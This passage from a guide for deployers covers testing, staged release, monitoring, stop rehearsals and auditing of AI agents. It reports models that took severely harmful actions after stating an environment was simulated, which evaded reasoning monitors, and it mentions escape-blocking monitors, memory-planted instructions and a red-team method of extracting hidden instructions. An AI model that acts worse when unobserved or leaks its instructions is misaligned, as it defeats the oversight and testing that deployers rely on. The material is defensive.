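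Safety benchmarks for models have the same limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of getting through a 520-prompt benchmark without producing any. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set the paper reviewed had 2,100.

These figures are for ideal tests, and tests of agents usually fall short. One reason is that teams run the same task many times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting such repeats as independent trials. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

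effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of times the team runs each task, and ρ measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the team runs 20 tasks 50 times each and sees no failures. Treating these runs as 1,000 independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If ρ is 0.2, the runs are equivalent to about 93 independent tests and the bound is about 3.2%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 20 and the bound is about 14%. The team can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so adding new tasks is safer than adding repeats.

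The tests must also resemble real use. Attackers look for situations that the testers haven't thought of. The agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use, so the true rate could be much lower. If an agent behaves better when observed, its rate of harmful actions would be higher in real use than in tests.

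Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the team's checks catch a share d of failures, the bound becomes roughly

3 / (n × d)

so 100 clean tests with checks that catch 60% of failures leave a possible rate of 5%. A related problem arises when a person approves each action during the trial. If the reviewer rejected the bad proposals, the clean record partly measures the reviewer, and the agent may do worse alone.

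A team can also invalidate the calculation by fixing a fault and continuing the same count. One failure in 100 tests gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the failure rate. If the team corrects the prompt and reports the other 99 tests as a run without failures, it is combining results from two different agents, so it should restart the count after the fix.

A simple software limit needs only a few well-chosen tests. A check that compares an order's total with EUR 5,000 doesn't fail at random, so tests at EUR 4,999.99, EUR 5,000 and EUR 5,000.01, plus one in dollars and one with a negative amount, will reveal more than thousands of tests with ordinary orders. This is another reason to put serious limits in software, since a team can test them thoroughly in an afternoon, while showing that a model will almost never make a certain mistake may take months.

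### Releasing the agent in stages

Testing leaves some risk, so the first release to real users should limit the possible damage. IMDA suggests restricting who can use the agent, which tools it has, or which systems it can reach.

In October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers access to two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, after testing for manipulation, made-up output and compromised tool servers. It added Claude Code in April 2026. The developers could use the agents only on systems that held less data and were not critical infrastructure, and they could not connect the agents to outside tools through MCP servers.

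During this period, GovTech built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the new safeguards. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case study. It makes the agents available to developers in other agencies, then to outside contractors. GovTech is opening the approved servers one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma, and giving its own staff access first.

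Some safeguards also proved too awkward in the first phase. Developers had to set up complicated containers on their own machines, so GovTech switched to the isolation built into the coding tools. GovTech also let agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking, which reduced the number of approvals. Problems like these are hard to find before people use the system.

The case study doesn't report how many incidents occurred or what result would have delayed the second phase. A deployer should decide in advance what results would expand or restrict an agent's use. For example, the purchasing agent might move from one department to three after 600 checked orders without an unauthorised action, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the rate of unauthorised actions if the orders are varied enough. One unauthorised payment would send it back to testing. Orders that nobody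 has checked shouldn't count towards the 600.

### Monitoring and rehearsing the stop

After launch, the company needs to know how to respond to each alert. IMDA suggests fixed thresholds, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time, along with software that looks for unusual behaviour. Less urgent alerts can wait for a scheduled review. For the purchasing agent, one refused payroll lookup might wait until a morning review, while five in a minute might cause the agent to be stopped.

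Monitors need testing too, and past incidents are useful for this. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of its evaluation incidents. The live monitors it had recently built to block escapes caught the behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents tested. Another set of monitors, which examine the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model had written that the environment was simulated. A company should therefore monitor actions and network traffic as well as the agent's account of what it is doing.

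The company should also rehearse stopping the agent. Somebody starts a long task in the test environment, presses the stop switch halfway through, and records how long the agent keeps acting. They then check for anything still active, such as queued orders, helper agents, scheduled jobs or logins. IMDA recommends keeping the stop switch, the outbound network rules and the logs in a separate system that the agent can't change.

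*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes "time-to-contain" as one of its security measures. An agent that makes 30 tool calls a minute will make 240 more if stopping it takes eight minutes. The switch itself may work in seconds, with the rest of the time spent finding someone with permission to press it. At least one rehearsal should take place at a weekend, since that is when the support agent in the earlier example issued its 400 mistaken refunds.

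Restarting a compromised agent may not be enough, because planted instructions can survive in its memory. IMDA advises rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean copy, checking its stored memory and connected services, and replacing its credentials. The team should save the logs first. By default, OpenClaw writes them to a temporary folder that empties when the computer restarts, so restarting too soon could destroy the best evidence of what happened.

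### Testing again after a change

A test record applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, including changes in the business, in the law and in the agent's performance. A company could attach specific tests to each trigger:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including ordinary tasks |
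| Edited prompt | A sample of ordinary tasks, every escalation test, and the forbidden actions that only the prompt prevents |
| New tool or wider permission | Every forbidden action, plus combinations of the new tool with the old ones |
| New limit, currency or type of purchase | The cases just above and below each limit |
| Unexplained behaviour | The failed case, several variations on it, and a check of the logs for earlier examples |

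Changing the model doesn't affect how the payroll system handles the agent's login, so the direct test of that login should give the same result as before. Repeating the test takes a few seconds and may catch a setting that somebody changed at the same time.

Some software changes too often for manual testing. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had received more than 100 updates by 27 April 2026, an average of more than one every two days. Postponing updates to avoid testing would be dangerous, because a public database listed over 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by then, more than ten of them critical. The sensible answer is to automate the forbidden-action tests and run them after every update. Running them every night as well would catch changes that a vendor doesn't announce.

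### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who receives a policy and a dashboard can't establish whether any of this happened. The following requests are harder to satisfy with paperwork:

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The pass criteria, dated before the tests, and all results, including failures | Whether the team changed the standard after seeing the results |
| The number of different tasks, the repeats of each, and the exact version tested | How much a "0% failure rate" is worth |
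| One forbidden action, attempted while the auditor watches | Whether the control works today |
| Ten actions chosen from the payment system and traced back to the agent's log | Actions that never reached the log |
| The date of the last stop rehearsal, the time it took, and what kept running | Whether anybody can stop the agent in practice |
| The list of changes beside the list of retests | Changes that nobody tested |
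| The results of planted requests, with the number of each kind | Whether human reviewers catch errors |

The second request matters because *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* found that developers sometimes report a failure rate of zero without saying how many tests they ran. A reader can't tell whether that means no failures in ten tests, no failures in 10,000, or a small rate rounded down to zero.

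The fourth request starts from the payment system because a search of the agent's log can't find records that are missing from it. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 evaluation runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident only after coming across that set in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

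### What developers publish and what outsiders test

A company that buys an agent will often find little of this evidence in public. The AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at several universities, examined 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four had published a safety and evaluation document about the agent itself. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and none from outside testers for 23. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations for only four of the 13 agents with very high autonomy.

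Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and some may have published more during 2026. Leon Staufer, who led the update, says many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. A buyer can't rely on the model's safety results instead, because they don't cover the tools, memory and permissions the vendor has added.

Published third-party tests of particular companies' agents are even rarer, but IMDA describes one. City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers questions about its business, and the company worried that employees could use the agent to see data they had no right to. It had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test this with seven user accounts and four areas of data, or 28 combinations.

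Knovel logged in with restricted accounts and moved towards forbidden subjects over several messages. For example, it asked about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. It compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, because a vague reply can still leak a figure. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the agent would correct them.

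IMDA's summary describes the method but not the results, so readers can't tell from it whether the company's access controls worked. Another deployer could still copy most of the test without hiring anyone, since it needs only a few accounts with different permissions and, for each account, a list of questions the agent should not answer.
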